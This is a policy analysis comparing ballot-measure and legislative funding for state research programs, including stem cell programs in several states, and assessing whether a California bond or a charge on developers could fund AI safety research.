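New Jersey already had heavy debts, and opponents of taxes campaigned against the measure alongside opponents of embryo research. The debts can't fully explain the result, because the same voters approved $200 million of borrowing that day to preserve open land and historic sites. Stem cell research was harder to win support for than cancer research. It divided voters on moral grounds, and its benefits must have seemed remote when California's program had just spent more than two years in court.

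Ohioans voted three times on the state's Third Frontier program, which Governor Bob Taft started in 2002 to develop technology industries. It funded research in fields such as energy, materials and medicine, and its supporters promoted it mainly as a source of jobs.

| Ohio vote | Research money | What came with it | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | $500 million | Nothing else | About 49% |
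| November 2005 | $500 million | $1.5 billion for roads, public works and industrial sites | About 54% |
| May 2010 | $700 million | Nothing else | About 62% |

After the measure lost narrowly, legislators attached the same research money to a much larger sum for roads, and voters approved the package. By 2010 the program had grantees and companies in many parts of the state, and voters renewed it by a wide margin even though unemployment was above 10 percent. That result counts against the theory that a bad economy explains California's close result in 2020. A bad economy may even help a measure that promises jobs, though it may hurt one that promises cures in the distant future.

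### What winners and losers had in common

Voters have approved eight measures and rejected two, counting the six votes in California and Texas. Most of the features that might explain these results appear among both the wins and the defeats.

- **The route to the ballot.** Legislatures referred both of the losing measures, but also all three of the Texas ones, which won easily.
- **Money.** Michelson's $45 million bought a worse result than DPRIT achieved with no registered campaign at all.
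- **The size of the bond.** The two defeats involved the smallest sums on the list, at $450 million and $500 million.
- **A named disease.** Cancer and dementia won comfortably in Texas. But Ohio won twice without a disease, and stem cells won in one state and lost in another.

Renewal is the most encouraging category for an existing institute, since all three programs that went back to voters survived. By then, grantees, patients and universities had a reason to campaign for them. But three wins are limited evidence, because all three would pass one time in eight if each vote were a coin toss. One of the three also came within about a percentage point of failing.

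Ten votes are too few to say much even about the overall success rate. If they were independent trials with the same chance of success, eight wins would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. But they are not independent, since three concern Ohio's program and three come from Texas, where nearly every amendment passes. The list is also incomplete, omitting Maine's votes on much smaller research bonds, for example. Sponsors tend to drop measures that poll badly, so the most informative defeats may never reach a ballot.

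The March 2028 vote will be more informative than most because California has never voted on a bond for science in general. It has approved three bonds for medical research, each with patients at the center of its advertising. The result will be of particular interest to CIRM's leaders because, if they decide to return to the ballot that November, they will be asking the same voters for more money eight months later.

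## The other route: stem cell programs funded by legislatures

After the federal limits of 2001, legislatures in Connecticut, Maryland and New York created programs between 2005 and 2007 to fund stem cell research, without a statewide vote or bonds. These programs funded the same science as CIRM in the same years, so comparing them with CIRM is the best available way to judge what California gained by going to the voters.

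*Follow the Money*, an article on state stem cell politics in 2005, reported that Illinois legislators were considering a surcharge on cosmetic surgery to raise about $1 billion over ten years. New Jersey's legislature had approved $150 million to build a stem cell institute, but voters later rejected a bond to pay for the research.

### What the legislatures promised and delivered

Connecticut acted first. Its law of June 15, 2005, provided $20 million at the start and $10 million a year from fiscal year 2008 to 2015, according to the State of Connecticut's *Stem Cell Research Program*. The yearly sums came from the state's legal settlement with tobacco companies.

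Maryland's 2006 law did not guarantee any money. The governor "may include" a sum for the fund in each budget, according to the General Assembly's fiscal note on the bill.

New York promised the most, $600 million. The state would provide $100 million in 2007 and up to $50 million a year after that from the Health Insurance Plan of New York, an insurer. Gawrylewski noted in *NY stem cells get green light* that it was unclear when the insurer's money would arrive. The statute also made grants from the program, known as NYSTEM, "subject to annual appropriations" (New York State Senate, *Empire state stem cell board*), so any later budget could abandon the $600 million plan.

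| | Connecticut | Maryland | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Public Act 05-149 (2005) | Maryland Stem Cell Research Act of 2006 | Chapter 58, Part H, of the laws of 2007 |
| Promised | $100 million over ten years | Nothing | $600 million over 11 years |
| Awarded | More than $90 million by June 2015 | Almost $213 million by the end of 2024 | $396 million by 2021 |
| Main source of money | Tobacco settlement | General revenue | State budget and, as planned, a health insurer |
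| Who chose the grants | An advisory committee, originally under the public health commissioner | A 15-member commission | A 13-member committee under the health commissioner |
| Position in 2026 | The fund exists in law but has no guaranteed money | Still funded | Closed |

The award totals come from Connecticut Innovations (2015), the state investment agency that took over the Connecticut program; the Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Technology Development Corporation* (2025); and the Wadsworth Center, the New York state laboratory that publishes NYSTEM's record.

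The next table gives the yearly sums. Maryland's figures are appropriations, except for two that are proposed budgets. Connecticut's are the amounts its law required, and New York's are the amounts it planned in 2007.

| Fiscal year | Maryland | Connecticut | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | $15 million (2007) | $20 million in all | None |
| 2008 | $23 million | $10 million | $100 million |
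| 2009 | $18 million | $10 million | Up to $50 million |
| 2010 | $12.4 million | $10 million | Up to $50 million |
| 2011–2013 | About $10.4 million a year (2013 proposed) | $10 million a year | Up to $50 million a year |
| 2014 | $10.4 million | $10 million | Up to $50 million |
| 2015 | $9.4 million | $10 million | Up to $50 million |
| 2016–2019 | About $9 million a year (calculated) | At least $10 million a year until October 2017, then no minimum | Up to $50 million a year until the $600 million was complete |
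| 2020–2023 | About $11.3 million a year (calculated) | No requirement | No new grants from April 2021 |
| 2024–2025 | $20.5 million a year | No requirement | None |
| 2026 | $15.5 million | No requirement | None |
| 2027 | $15.5 million (proposed) | No requirement | None |

The calculated figures are what remains after subtracting the known years from the totals that Maryland's budget analysts published.

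### How New York's program ended

NYSTEM was in trouble long before the state closed it. Cook, drawing on reporting by the journal Science, writes in *New York axes stem cell funding in this year's budget* that its board stopped meeting in 2016 and that researchers who applied that year did not receive their money until 2018. In 2020 the program invited applications for another $50 million, enough for about 70 awards, but never awarded the money.

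The budget that legislators approved in April 2021 barred new grants as of April 1, though existing contracts could run until 2025. A spokesman for the state budget office said the research should continue "within academic and private research communities rather than the Department of Health" (Kaufman, 2021, *In blow to health care's innovation economy, state cancels funding*). This is a strange reason, because NYSTEM's scientists already worked at universities and research centers, and the department only paid for their work.

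The pandemic had strained the state's budget, which probably explains the timing better, but not why the board had stopped meeting four years earlier. Governor Andrew Cuomo had announced a $650 million life sciences initiative in 2016, and Kaufman thought the state's interest had shifted toward turning research into businesses.

Ten Nobel laureates in New York, none of them funded by NYSTEM, had written to the state's leaders urging them to keep the program, according to AMSNY (2022), the association of New York's medical schools. The leaders were not bound by the letter, whereas California's governor and legislature would have needed voters' approval to end CIRM.

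Crain's New York Business' *Stem cell research hits inflection point a year after New York halts* (2022) reported that Todd Evans, a Weill Cornell Medicine researcher who had been using stem cells to study heart disease, was among the scientists looking for other money a year after the state halted funding. *30,000 New York jobs depend on shaky federal research funding* (2025), also from Crain's, pointed out that New York had nothing on the scale of CIRM or CPRIT to fall back on when the federal government moved to cut research funding that year.

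The program's statute expired at the end of 2025. The New York State Senate's *S 10454* (2026), a bill to revive the board and make it permanent, went to committee in May 2026. That month the medical schools welcomed a state budget with $65 million for biotechnology and $8.5 million for spinal cord injury research, according to AMSNY's *More than $78 million investment reinforces state's leadership in scientific innovation* (2026), but their list did not include NYSTEM. A surcharge on traffic violations funds the spinal cord program. This dedicated revenue may have helped it last, although it is also much cheaper than NYSTEM.

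### Maryland: twenty budgets without a guarantee

Maryland's fund has received money in every fiscal year from 2007 to 2026. The Washington Times (2007) reported that it began under a Republican governor, Robert Ehrlich, and that his Democratic successor, Martin O'Malley, proposed adding $10 million to its $15 million budget. Early support from both parties must have helped, since neither party could treat the fund as the other's project.

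It nearly collapsed in its third year. O'Malley asked for $23 million for fiscal 2009, legislative analysts recommended no funding, and a Senate subcommittee voted for $5 million. Linda Powers, who chaired the fund's commission, told Buckelew, a reporter for Baltimore's Daily Record, that $5 million would effectively stop the program. She argued that few good scientists would spend two months on an application if the state might fund only four people.

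The fund got $18 million in the end. But amid the recession, the next year's budget fell to $12.4 million, although O'Malley had proposed $18.4 million, according to SSTI's *Maryland Budget Proposal Increases Support for State's Bio 2020 Initiative*. The state also took $2 million out of the fund for general use in fiscal 2011, according to a later Maryland General Assembly fiscal note.

Researchers kept applying anyway. World Stem Cell Summit's *2009 facts from Maryland stem cell* (2009) counted 85 applications in the first year and 147 in the third. In fiscal 2011 there were 180, and the fund supported 36 of them. In fiscal 2015 it could pay for 29 of 175, according to *Maryland Stem Cell Research Commission funds 29 new research* (2015) from TEDCO, the state-backed technology corporation that houses the fund.

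Maryland protected individual scientists from these swings by setting aside the money for every year of a grant when the commission awarded it. A researcher with a three-year, $1.5 million grant therefore did not have to worry that the 2008 budget fight would affect funding for the second and third years. Money that the commission does not award stays in the fund for later rounds, although the $2 million transfer showed that the state could still take unspent money. Setting aside the full grant does not help the next applicant, but it gives a grantee much of the security that CIRM's founders wanted from ten years of bonds, and any legislature could do the same.

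Maryland is thus a clear exception to the claim that only a ballot measure can make a state research program last. In 2020, while CIRM was preparing to shut down, Maryland's fund committed more than $8 million to new research, according to Sage Policy Group's *The Economic Contributions of the Maryland Stem Cell Research Fund* (2021). The fund lasted without paying for itself. That study, which the fund commissioned, attributed only $13.8 million in state and local taxes to about $170 million of grants.

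Maryland is only a limited exception, though. The fund's budget was barely higher in 2026 than in 2007, even before adjusting for almost 20 years of inflation, and for much of the time between it was less than half its early peak. Legislators can easily restore such a small budget after a bad year, and they have little to gain by abolishing the fund. Nobody knows whether they would have kept supporting a program that cost $300 million a year.

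Luck may also have helped the program survive. If each budget had a 5 percent chance of ending it, the program would still last through 20 budgets about 36 percent of the time. One surviving fund out of three is roughly what might be expected from a method that works only some of the time.

### Connecticut: a promise kept, then left to lapse

Connecticut kept its funding promise better than New York did. Within ten years it had awarded more than 90 percent of the promised $100 million to over 190 projects, mostly because the founding law specified both the yearly amount and the tobacco money that would pay for it.

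In 2014 legislators widened the program from stem cells to regenerative medicine, moved it from the health department to Connecticut Innovations, and extended its funding to June 2019. The Connecticut General Statutes (2016) still required "not less than ten million dollars" a year, but a 2017 budget law replaced those words with "funds", as the Connecticut General Statutes (2018) show. The fund still had to have money available, but the law no longer set a minimum amount.

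In 2023 legislators ended the advisory committee's role and let the chief executive of Connecticut Innovations make the awards, according to the Connecticut General Statutes' *Regenerative Medicine Research Fund* (2026). The fund remains in law, but the statute does not specify an amount for it.

Connecticut's main public source of money for the life sciences is now a different fund, which invests in young companies. Hartford Business Journal's *With nearly $125M invested, bill proposes $25M boost* reported that the fund has put almost $125 million into more than 100 companies since 2013 and has about $60 million left. The state borrows to finance it, and legislators can authorize more borrowing without asking voters. Because a new company can repay an investment, borrowing for this fund is easier to defend than borrowing for basic research grants. The fund is less useful to a Yale scientist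 who wants to study how stem cells develop.

### Did the programs produce more science?

The most direct comparison is *Assessing state stem cell programs in the United States* (Alberta, Cheng, Jackson and colleagues, 2015). It examined papers from 2006 to 2013 on human embryonic stem cells and on reprogrammed adult cells, the two types most relevant to the federal dispute. CIRM's *Investing in research advances stem cell science* describes how the study compared the share of American papers with at least one author in each of four states (California, Connecticut, Maryland and New York) before and after state funding began. The study also counted the papers that credited each state's program.

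Scientists in California and Connecticut produced more than expected, based on the output of scientists elsewhere. Maryland and New York only kept pace with other states, according to SSTI. Aaron Levine, the study's senior researcher, thought state money appeared to have contributed to the results in the two leading states, California Stem Cell Report reported.

Connecticut also joined the leaders, with about $10 million a year from its legislature, so a state did not need a ballot measure or billions of dollars to raise its output. Timing may matter more, because California and Connecticut approved their first grants in 2005 and 2006, when federal limits were tight and few other sources of funding existed. The other two states started later.

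The study has several weaknesses as a test of funding methods. It counted papers regardless of quality, and a paper counted for a state if just one author was based there. Reprogrammed cells were new in 2006, so there was hardly any earlier record to compare with. The states that acted first may have done so because their universities were already strong in the field. Four states are too few to separate these explanations statistically.

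*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* divided states by when they began funding embryonic stem cell work. The early group was California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey. Publications followed similar trends in all the groups until about 2007, then rose sharply in the early states and fell in states with no program. The similar earlier trends make this better evidence that state money had an effect. However, part of the gain could have come from scientists moving between states, which would raise California's total without adding to the country's.

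The other study, *State performance in pluripotent and adult stem cell research, 2009-2016* (2018), compared each state's stem cell papers with its wider biomedical research. California and Connecticut again did unusually well, but so did Maryland, Massachusetts and Wisconsin. Maryland's improvement could mean that small, regular grants take longer to lead to published papers, or that the two studies used different comparisons. Wisconsin had its own advantage, since James Thomson had first grown human embryonic stem cells there. The study concluded only that favorable state policy might be one of several causes.

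None of this measures benefit to patients. NYSTEM-funded research contributed to BlueRock Therapeutics, which Bayer bought in 2019 at a valuation of about $1 billion. But that price reflects what the buyer expected the company to achieve, and the sale of Forty Seven in California showed that such expectations can be wrong.

### Speed, cost and control

Connecticut made its first awards, worth $19.78 million, on November 21, 2006, 17 months after its governor signed the law. CIRM, though tied up in court, also paid its first grants 17 months after its founding vote, using money from philanthropists. Maryland was probably faster, since its law took effect in July 2006 and it made grants from its first budget, which ended the following June. CIRM's disadvantage was that it had less money to use before its first bond sale.

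Running costs don't strongly favor either method. Maryland's fund has three staff and awarded an average of $12.3 million a year from fiscal 2020 to 2024, or about $4 million per employee. CIRM had 53 staff in 2012 and a long-run average of about $230 million a year, which also works out to about $4 million per employee. The comparison is rough, because Maryland's fund also relies on TEDCO's other employees and CIRM has had buildings and large clinical trials to supervise. The larger difference is the interest on the bonds, which a legislature avoids if it pays for grants out of current revenue.

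Conflicts of interest appeared under both methods. Jesse Reynolds, a critic of the state programs, wrote in *Stem Cell Gold Rush* (2006) that Connecticut's law required two-thirds of its grant committee to be people involved in stem cell research, who might want grants themselves. The Institute of Medicine later counted far fewer members whose employers received grants, but Reynolds's figure covered a broader group, and the membership may have changed.

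Maryland uses reviewers from other states, as CPRIT does. Yet all 69 of its grants to university faculty for early research from 2020 to 2024 went to Johns Hopkins or the University of Maryland. This is unsurprising in a state with two dominant research universities, though critics found a similar concentration at CIRM suspicious. New York tried to limit concentration by barring any institution from receiving more than 25 percent of the money appropriated for a round unless two-thirds of the funding committee agreed. Such a cap could exclude a better application, but it would have been easy to add to Proposition 71.

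Legislatures were clearly better at correcting their programs. Maryland's program grew from three kinds of grant to seven, and legislators could let it buy shares in companies by passing an ordinary bill. Connecticut's legislators moved their program to a new agency and widened its field in one session. CIRM needed almost six years and a 70 percent vote to remove a limit on its staff. But the power to change a program by ordinary bill also made it easy to close. Connecticut's legislators used such a bill to remove the $10 million minimum, and New York's used one to stop all new grants.

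### The vote, the bonds and California's size

California awarded far more than the other states, partly because it has more people. The table shows each program's average annual awards per resident, using rounded state populations.

| Program | Period | Average awarded per year | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM | 2005–2025 | $230 million | $5.90 |
| Connecticut | 2005–2015 | $9 million | $2.50 |
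| Maryland | 2007–2024 | $12 million | $2.00 |
| New York | 2007–2021 | $28 million | $1.50 |

CIRM's yearly awards were about 19 times Maryland's. California has between six and seven times as many people, so it awarded about three times as much per resident. Population explains even less of the gap with New York, a rich state with half of California's population and many leading medical schools. New York awarded about a quarter as much per resident as California.

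The effects of the vote and the bonds are harder to separate, because CIRM and CPRIT had both. Two programs have had only one. Texas voters approved cash instead of bonds for DPRIT, but that institute has not yet opened. Connecticut's investment fund is financed by bonds without a popular vote, and it has outlasted the state's guaranteed money for research grants. This suggests that borrowing can sustain a program without a popular vote, though legislators may like the fund because its investments could earn a return.

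Comparing NYSTEM with CPRIT also suggests that the bonds mattered. Both programs needed their legislatures to release money. Texas legislators restored CPRIT's funding after its scandal, while New York legislators closed NYSTEM even though it had had no comparable scandal. Closing NYSTEM immediately freed cash for other spending, whereas closing CPRIT would mainly have saved debt service in later years and done much less to help balance that year's budget. But Texas legislators would also have been overruling 61 percent of the voters, and there is no way to know which consideration mattered more to them.

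The vote made its clearest difference in California, where it put CIRM's money beyond the legislature's reach. It probably also made the large sum possible, since no legislature in this group came close to spending $300 million a year on stem cells, and Maryland's balked at $23 million. The case for a ballot measure is much weaker for a program of $10 million or $20 million a year. Maryland has funded a program of that size for two decades without the cost of a campaign, a lawsuit over bonds or 30 years of interest.

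## Could a state ballot measure fund AI safety research?

Most of the research measures states have put to voters were for medicine, but a state could borrow for AI safety research in the same way. Whether that would be sensible depends on what the research costs, how long its results stay useful, and who would campaign for the measure.

AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend, detecting when they don't, and limiting the harm if they fail. A researcher might test whether a model will help someone break into a computer network, study the calculations inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers, or design a way for people to monitor a system and shut it down. Regulators need reliable tests of this kind, but a research grant does not impose rules on any company.

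### What the money would buy

The main costs of AI safety research are salaries, computing and access to models. An institute would have to hire from the same small pool of specialists as AI companies, which can pay much more than universities. With $100 million a year, it could spend $50 million on 200 researchers at $250,000 each, including benefits and overhead, and $40 million on computing, leaving $10 million for access to models and administration. These figures are only an illustration, since no state has run such an institute.

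Access is the hardest of these to buy. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone with enough computing power can study those models in full. Others sell access through an online service, which shows researchers a model's answers but not the calculations behind them. Researchers need the company's consent to study those calculations, however large their grant. CIRM's grantees depended much less on companies' cooperation, because a laboratory with money and legal permission could derive its own stem cells.

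California and New York have both made plans to provide computing for AI researchers. California's main AI safety law, *SB 53*, passed in 2025 and deals mostly with what large developers must disclose. It also provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it. CalCompute's funding was therefore less secure at the start than that of Connecticut's stem cell program, whose founding law named a yearly sum.

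New York's Empire AI is further along. Governor Kathy Hochul announced this consortium of universities in 2024, with more than $400 million in planned funding, including up to $275 million from the state. Its shared computing center is at the University at Buffalo. New York's legislature approves the state's share through the budget, as it did for the stem cell program it later closed. The machines the consortium already owns are safer from cuts than future grants, because closing the center would recover little of their cost. But they will need replacing, and a later legislature could refuse to pay. Empire AI serves AI research in general and is not a grant program for safety.

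### Who can put a measure on the ballot

Citizens can propose ordinary laws in 21 states, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. In 14 of them a measure can go straight to voters, and in nine the legislature considers it first (two states allow both routes). MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* puts the total at 20.

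Fewer states let citizens propose spending. The constitutions of Alaska, Montana and Wyoming bar initiatives from appropriating money. In Missouri and Nevada, an initiative that spends money generally has to raise it too, so a charge on AI companies would fit those rules better than a bond. Supporters in Texas, New York, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey would have to persuade the legislature, because citizens there cannot put a law on the statewide ballot.

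California is the obvious place to try, since voters there have already approved three research bonds that began as initiatives. A statute needed 546,651 valid signatures to qualify for the November 2026 ballot. The average initiative campaign in 2024 cost almost $8.5 million, or $15.08 per required signature, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. Dividing the total by the cost per signature gives about 560,000 signatures, so the $8.5 million probably covers getting on the ballot but not the campaign to win the vote. Robert Klein's campaign raised more than twice that amount in 2020 and barely won.

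A constitutional amendment needed 874,641 signatures, which would cost about $13.2 million at the same rate. Both thresholds will change for 2028 because they depend on the number of votes cast for governor in November 2026.

Most initiatives never reach the ballot. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that Californians have submitted 2,152 since the process began in 1911. Only 19 percent qualified for the ballot, and voters passed 35 percent of the 401 that appeared there, so about one in 15 succeeded. Many of these measures never had serious backing, so the rate is a poor guide to the chances of a well-funded research bond, but a group of researchers without a rich sponsor should take it seriously.

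### The AI measures filed for 2026

In late 2025, sponsors filed five AI initiatives in California. None would have sold bonds or set up a program of research grants.

Alexander Oldham filed two such measures on December 1. One would have created a California AI Safety Commission, which could review companies' safety plans and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in their systems' capabilities. The measure would have charged the largest developers up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue or, in some cases, an amount based on their research spending in the state, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026). The state could have lent the commission up to $10 million to start, and the companies' payments would have covered its running costs, tens of millions of dollars a year.

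The money would have gone into a California AI Safety Fund, which the commission could have used only to carry out the measure. Oldham's other proposal came slightly closer to funding research. It would have collected 1 to 2 percent of California revenue from certain AI companies with public benefit or nonprofit status, and held a yearly public competition for better ways to keep AI safe and under human control. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026) describes the competition but mentions no prizes or grants. The sponsor of the AI Safety Commission measure withdrew it on February 26, 2026, three weeks after the state had cleared it for signature gathering.

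Another proposal came from the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and Poornima Ramarao, whose son had worked at OpenAI. It would have created a state board that could reverse a research charity's conversion into a for-profit company.

The remaining two dealt with children's use of chatbots. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, filed one in October 2025 after Governor Newsom vetoed a bill it had backed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed a rival measure in December that largely repeated existing law, CalMatters reported. Each would have canceled the other if it won more votes. In January 2026 the sponsors merged their proposals into a constitutional amendment, which Common Sense Media (2026) presented as the country's strongest protection for young people.

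Other advocates disagreed. In March, the privacy group EPIC joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure (EPIC, 2026). The coalition objected that the measure would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write the rules for its own products. The measure did not reach the November ballot.

On September 10, Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, a chatbot safety law that OpenAI publicly supported, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law requires independent child safety audits and yearly risk assessments, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative before the election, which gives them time to negotiate a bill with legislators. The sequence of events is consistent with such a negotiation,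 but it does not show that the initiative caused the law.

Supporters of AI safety research could use the same strategy. A credible initiative might persuade legislators to create a grant program without a campaign or a public vote. The chatbot dispute also shows the risk that a company opposed to a measure could file a milder one to compete with it.

### Whether Senate Bill 895 would pay for AI safety research

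AI safety research would probably be eligible for money from Senate Bill 895, the $7.5 billion science bond that Californians will vote on in March 2028. The bill's final text, as posted on the bill-tracking website GovBuddy, does not mention AI, but it lists "emerging technologies" among the fields its new foundation can fund and also allows it to fund fields not on the list.

The bill also covers the "Bet" and "Accelerate" sectors in the state's economic development plan. California Jobs First, which publishes the plan, lists AI as a high-tech sector, and a California Senate chart places it in the "Bet" group. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, entrepreneurs and researchers in these sectors may need help getting capital. The governor's business office can update the plan without a vote. If the office removed AI, researchers could still apply under emerging technologies.

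Eligibility alone does not make AI safety a priority, because the foundation has to favor research that has lost federal money and research that can expand California's economy and create good jobs. A university team that lost a federal grant for testing AI systems could make a strong application, but a new team that wanted to show a popular product was unsafe would have a harder time, since its findings might reduce a California company's sales.

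Some of the bill's other provisions suit a young field better. At least 10 percent of the fund, or about $750 million, must go to ambitious projects with concrete aims, modelled on those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The bill also states an intent to support early-career scientists and projects riskier than those federal agencies usually fund. Developing a reliable way to detect when an AI system is deceiving its users would fit the DARPA model, because a project manager could set a target and test whether a team had met it.

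The council that awards the money will have up to 15 members, nine of them appointed by the governor. No seat is reserved for an AI specialist. The council can set up expert panels to review applications, but a panelist may not have a collaborative or commercial relationship with an applicant. The rule is sensible but could be hard to apply in AI, where many specialists have worked with one of a few companies. Companies can also apply, so the foundation could end up paying an AI developer to study its own products.

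The bill also requires grantees to share their data with other researchers unless disclosure could impair national security. A team that discovers how to defeat a model's safeguards might want to keep the details private until the developer has fixed the problem, and it is not obvious that the exception would cover every such case. The bill requires free access to published research but does not appear to require immediate publication.

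If AI safety research received 2 percent of the $6.5 billion left after funding university buildings, it would get $130 million, or $13 million a year for ten years. Maryland's stem cell fund has awarded about that much annually in recent years. The money would help university teams, but it would be far less than the budget of an institute like CIRM.

An earlier bill, Senate Bill 607, came closer to naming the field. One version would have expressly allowed a group of University of California science institutes to concentrate on AI, and another contained the original $23 billion research bond. Legislators later replaced the text, and according to CalMatters' *SB 607* (2026), the bill became a law about loans to the Golden Gate Bridge district. An initiative's sponsors know what text voters will see, but a bill's supporters have to watch for changes until the final vote.

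### Whether federal policy could block the money

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to start legal challenges against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. Klaus and colleagues noted that the order suggested leaving lawful child safety rules to the states.

A research bond seems fairly safe from such a challenge. The usual legal argument is that federal law overrides a state rule, or that the rule interferes with trade between states, but a state that awards grants from its own money imposes no rule on anyone. Courts have not had to decide this for an AI safety fund, so the point is not settled.

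Adding regulation to the measure would increase the risk. A charge on AI developers alone, or a duty to open their models to state-funded researchers, would give a company or the federal government more to challenge. The order also told federal agencies to consider putting conditions on some discretionary grants, so a state might have to weigh its new research money against federal money it already receives. Sponsors who want both a research fund and a regulator would do better to propose them separately, so that a lawsuit over the regulator could not delay the grants.

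### A $1 billion example

Borrowing $1 billion at 4.5 percent and repaying it in equal yearly payments over 25 years costs about $67 million a year, or $1.69 billion in all. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' estimate for SB 895 works out to about $60 million a year per billion, which is lower because the committee assumed a lower interest rate and a longer term.

If the state sold $100 million of bonds at the start of each year for ten years, its annual payments would begin at $6.7 million, reach $67 million in year 10 and end in year 34. The table compares this with paying $100 million a year from the budget and with charging AI developers.

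| | Staged bonds | Yearly appropriations | Charge on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for research | $100 million a year for ten years | The same, if no legislature cuts it | The same, if enough revenue comes in |
| Cost to general revenue | $6.7 million in year 1, $67 million in years 10 to 25 | $100 million a year | Little, apart from a start-up loan |
| Total payments | $1.69 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
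| Last payment | Year 34 | Year 10 | Year 10 |
| Main threat to the program | Delay from lawsuits | A bad budget year | Lawsuits, or companies avoiding the charge |

As with the medical bonds, the totals are equal after discounting, at about $827 million for both the bonds and the appropriations.

A charge of 0.5 percent would raise $100 million a year if it applied to $20 billion of California revenue. A developer with $50 billion in worldwide revenue, a tenth of it from California, would owe $25 million, so four such developers would be enough. The rates of 1 to 2 percent in Oldham's other measure would raise the same amount on $5 billion to $10 billion of California revenue.

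Who has to pay matters as much as the rate. Oldham's AI Safety Commission would have covered only companies doing substantial AI research in California. A company could have moved its laboratories to another state, kept its Californian customers and stopped paying. The Legislative Analyst's Office warned that companies might change their research and investment decisions in response. A charge on sales in California, wherever the company does its research, would be harder to avoid.

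A charge that pays for general research would probably count as a tax under California's constitution, because it would do more than cover the cost of regulating the companies. Legislators need a two-thirds vote in each house to pass a tax, while voters can approve one by initiative with a simple majority. This lower threshold gives a ballot measure an advantage even though the charge involves no borrowing.

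### Borrowing for equipment that ages

Long-term bonds are a particularly bad way to buy computers, because the machines become outdated before the debt is repaid. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years, an accounting estimate but a reasonable guide to how long the machines stay competitive.

Suppose the institute spends $40 million of its first year's money on computing, and the state borrows that money for 25 years. After five years the state would still owe about $35 million, and the institute would need new machines. If it bought a new set every five years in the same way, by year 21 taxpayers would be paying $13.5 million a year for five sets, while researchers used only the latest. Repaying the debt on each set over five years would cost $9.1 million a year, with no debt left when the machines wore out.

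If the state rents computing, it avoids the risk of owning obsolete machines, but it is then borrowing to cover a recurring expense. The state should instead pay for computing from appropriations or a charge on developers, and keep any long-term borrowing for things that last, such as a laboratory building. Training new researchers may also qualify, since someone who enters the field at 25 could work in it for 40 years.

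Research results are harder to classify. A method for understanding how models represent information might be useful for decades, while a safety test of one company's current product could be out of date within a year, although the public may need the test more urgently. A bond could reasonably pay for the first kind of work, but the second is closer to an inspection service, which a state should pay for from current revenue.

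### The time between a vote and a grant

CIRM paid its first grants 17 months after voters approved it and sold its first bonds after 35 months. Californians can next vote on an initiative in November 2028. At CIRM's pace, an AI safety institute approved then would pay its first grants in April 2030 and sell its first bonds in October 2031.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If Californians had approved a research bond that month and it had met the same delay as CIRM's, the first bonds would have gone on sale in October 2025. By then the governor had vetoed one major AI safety bill, SB 1047, and signed another, SB 53.

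Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, judged by how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubled every four months, it would grow about 19-fold in 17 months and more than 400-fold in 35. The four-month doubling time is an assumption, and progress could slow, but even at a much slower pace, the first grantees would be studying very different systems from the ones voters had in mind.

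The delay is an argument against writing detailed research topics into a measure. It is a weaker argument against funding the field at all, because the AI systems of 2031 will also need testing. A legislature could act faster, and so could the foundation under SB 895, because it could borrow from general revenue before its first bond sale. If voters approve that bond in March 2028, a 17-month delay would put its first grants in August 2029.

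### The case for a measure

Steady funding may matter more in AI safety than in medicine. When a stem cell grant ends, a scientist usually looks for another academic post. An AI researcher can often move to a company for much higher pay, but may then be unable to publish or criticize that employer. A five-year grant with the full sum set aside would give that researcher a reason to stay.

Public money would also let researchers test companies' claims without depending on those companies for their salaries. Federal grants can do this too, but they are less secure than they were, and a state fund would give researchers an alternative. Zinshteyn reported that the Trump administration had searched for keywords to find science grants to cancel and had proposed letting political appointees decide which applications to fund.

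Supporters could add that a ballot measure protects the money from company lobbyists. A program that needs a new appropriation every year gives lobbyists an annual chance to weaken it. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the 2025 chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed.

This last argument is only partly right, because a ballot measure protects the money after the vote, but anyone who can pay for advertising can try to sway the campaign. CalMatters reported that Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent $200 million in 2020 to pass Proposition 22, an initiative that exempted them from a California employment law. That is more than four times what Michelson gave to Proposition 38.

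AI companies might not oppose a research bond, since it would regulate nobody and taxpayers would pay for work the companies would otherwise have to fund themselves. They would have more reason to fight a charge on their revenue. So the easiest version to pass may also be the one that requires the least from the companies creating the risk.

### The case against

The medical campaigns could feature patients, but AI safety research has no comparable group. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, prominently supported the chatbot law, but they were asking for rules on existing products. Research that might prevent an accident is harder to campaign for, because nobody can identify the people it would save.

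Polls do not fill that gap. MultiState cited a survey in which 72 to 79 percent of respondents thought AI companies should be liable for various kinds of chatbot advice. When Klaus and colleagues asked Californians about family members using AI for companionship, 46 percent were concerned and 43 percent were not. Neither question was about borrowing $1 billion for research. Someone who wants companies to pay for harm they cause may well object to funding research through taxes.

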